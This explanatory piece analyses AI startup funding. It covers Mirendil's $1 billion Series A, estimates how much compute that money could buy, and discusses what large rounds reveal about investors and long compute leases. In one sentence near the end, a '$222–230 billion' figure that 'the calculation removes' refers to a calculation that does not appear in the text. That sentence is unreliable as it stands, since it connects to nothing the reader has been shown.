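Mirendil, an AI research laboratory, raised $1 billion in November 2026 in a Series A, usually a startup's first large round. Its founders Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta previously worked at Google and Anthropic, and others on the founding team came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The sum and the founders' backgrounds are from Chittum (2026), *Series A funding has skyrocketed in 2026. Founders aren’t getting more chances*.

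Chittum's article leaves most of the five questions open. It mentions no instalments or conditions, names no investors, and describes no compute contract. Roseanne Wincek, an investor in early-stage startups, told Chittum that founders with outstanding résumés can raise very large rounds "with a deck and nothing else", and Chittum gives Mirendil as an example. The company therefore probably has little revenue, and the $1 billion has to cover all its spending.

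The sum is therefore an upper limit. If Mirendil has received all of it and spends half, $500 million, on compute over two years, it could rent about 5,400 chips around the clock at about $5.30 per chip-hour, the rate in Anthropic's first contract with SpaceX. Anthropic rented some 325,000 chips under that contract, about 60 times as many. Mirendil could instead spend most of the $500 million on a single training run of 10²⁶ operations, which would cost roughly $370 million at the same rate and leave little for the experiments that come before such a run.

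This estimate could change depending on who the investors are. If they include a cloud company and part of the money is cloud credit, more than half may go to compute, but Mirendil might then be unable to switch to a cheaper provider.

### What headline rounds are good for

A round with new outside investors is good evidence of what those investors expect. OpenAI's difficulty in filling its autumn 2026 round showed investors' doubts sooner than any published accounts could. Waymo's outside investors supplied little of the money, but they helped set a price that Alphabet could not have tested alone.

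US startups raised $42 billion in early-stage Series A rounds through October 2026, 60% more than a year earlier. The number of rounds stayed near its recent average of about 1,200 a year, so investors are putting more money into each company. Part of the increase only covers higher costs. Wincek points to salaries in San Francisco and the price of compute, and the research firm Gartner reported in October that memory prices had more than doubled in 12 months. A startup may therefore need a larger round than it would have a year ago to get the same number of chips.

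Funding rounds also show whether a developer can sign long contracts, because cloud companies want customers that can survive a bad year. Startups can use the $222–230 billion that the calculation removes as unspent to back leases and minimum payments, and much of it will go toward rent in 2027 and later.

According to Williams, Anthropic needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to earn back what it has promised to spend, despite the cash it has. OpenAI needed Nvidia to guarantee its Ohio leases even after its $122 billion round.
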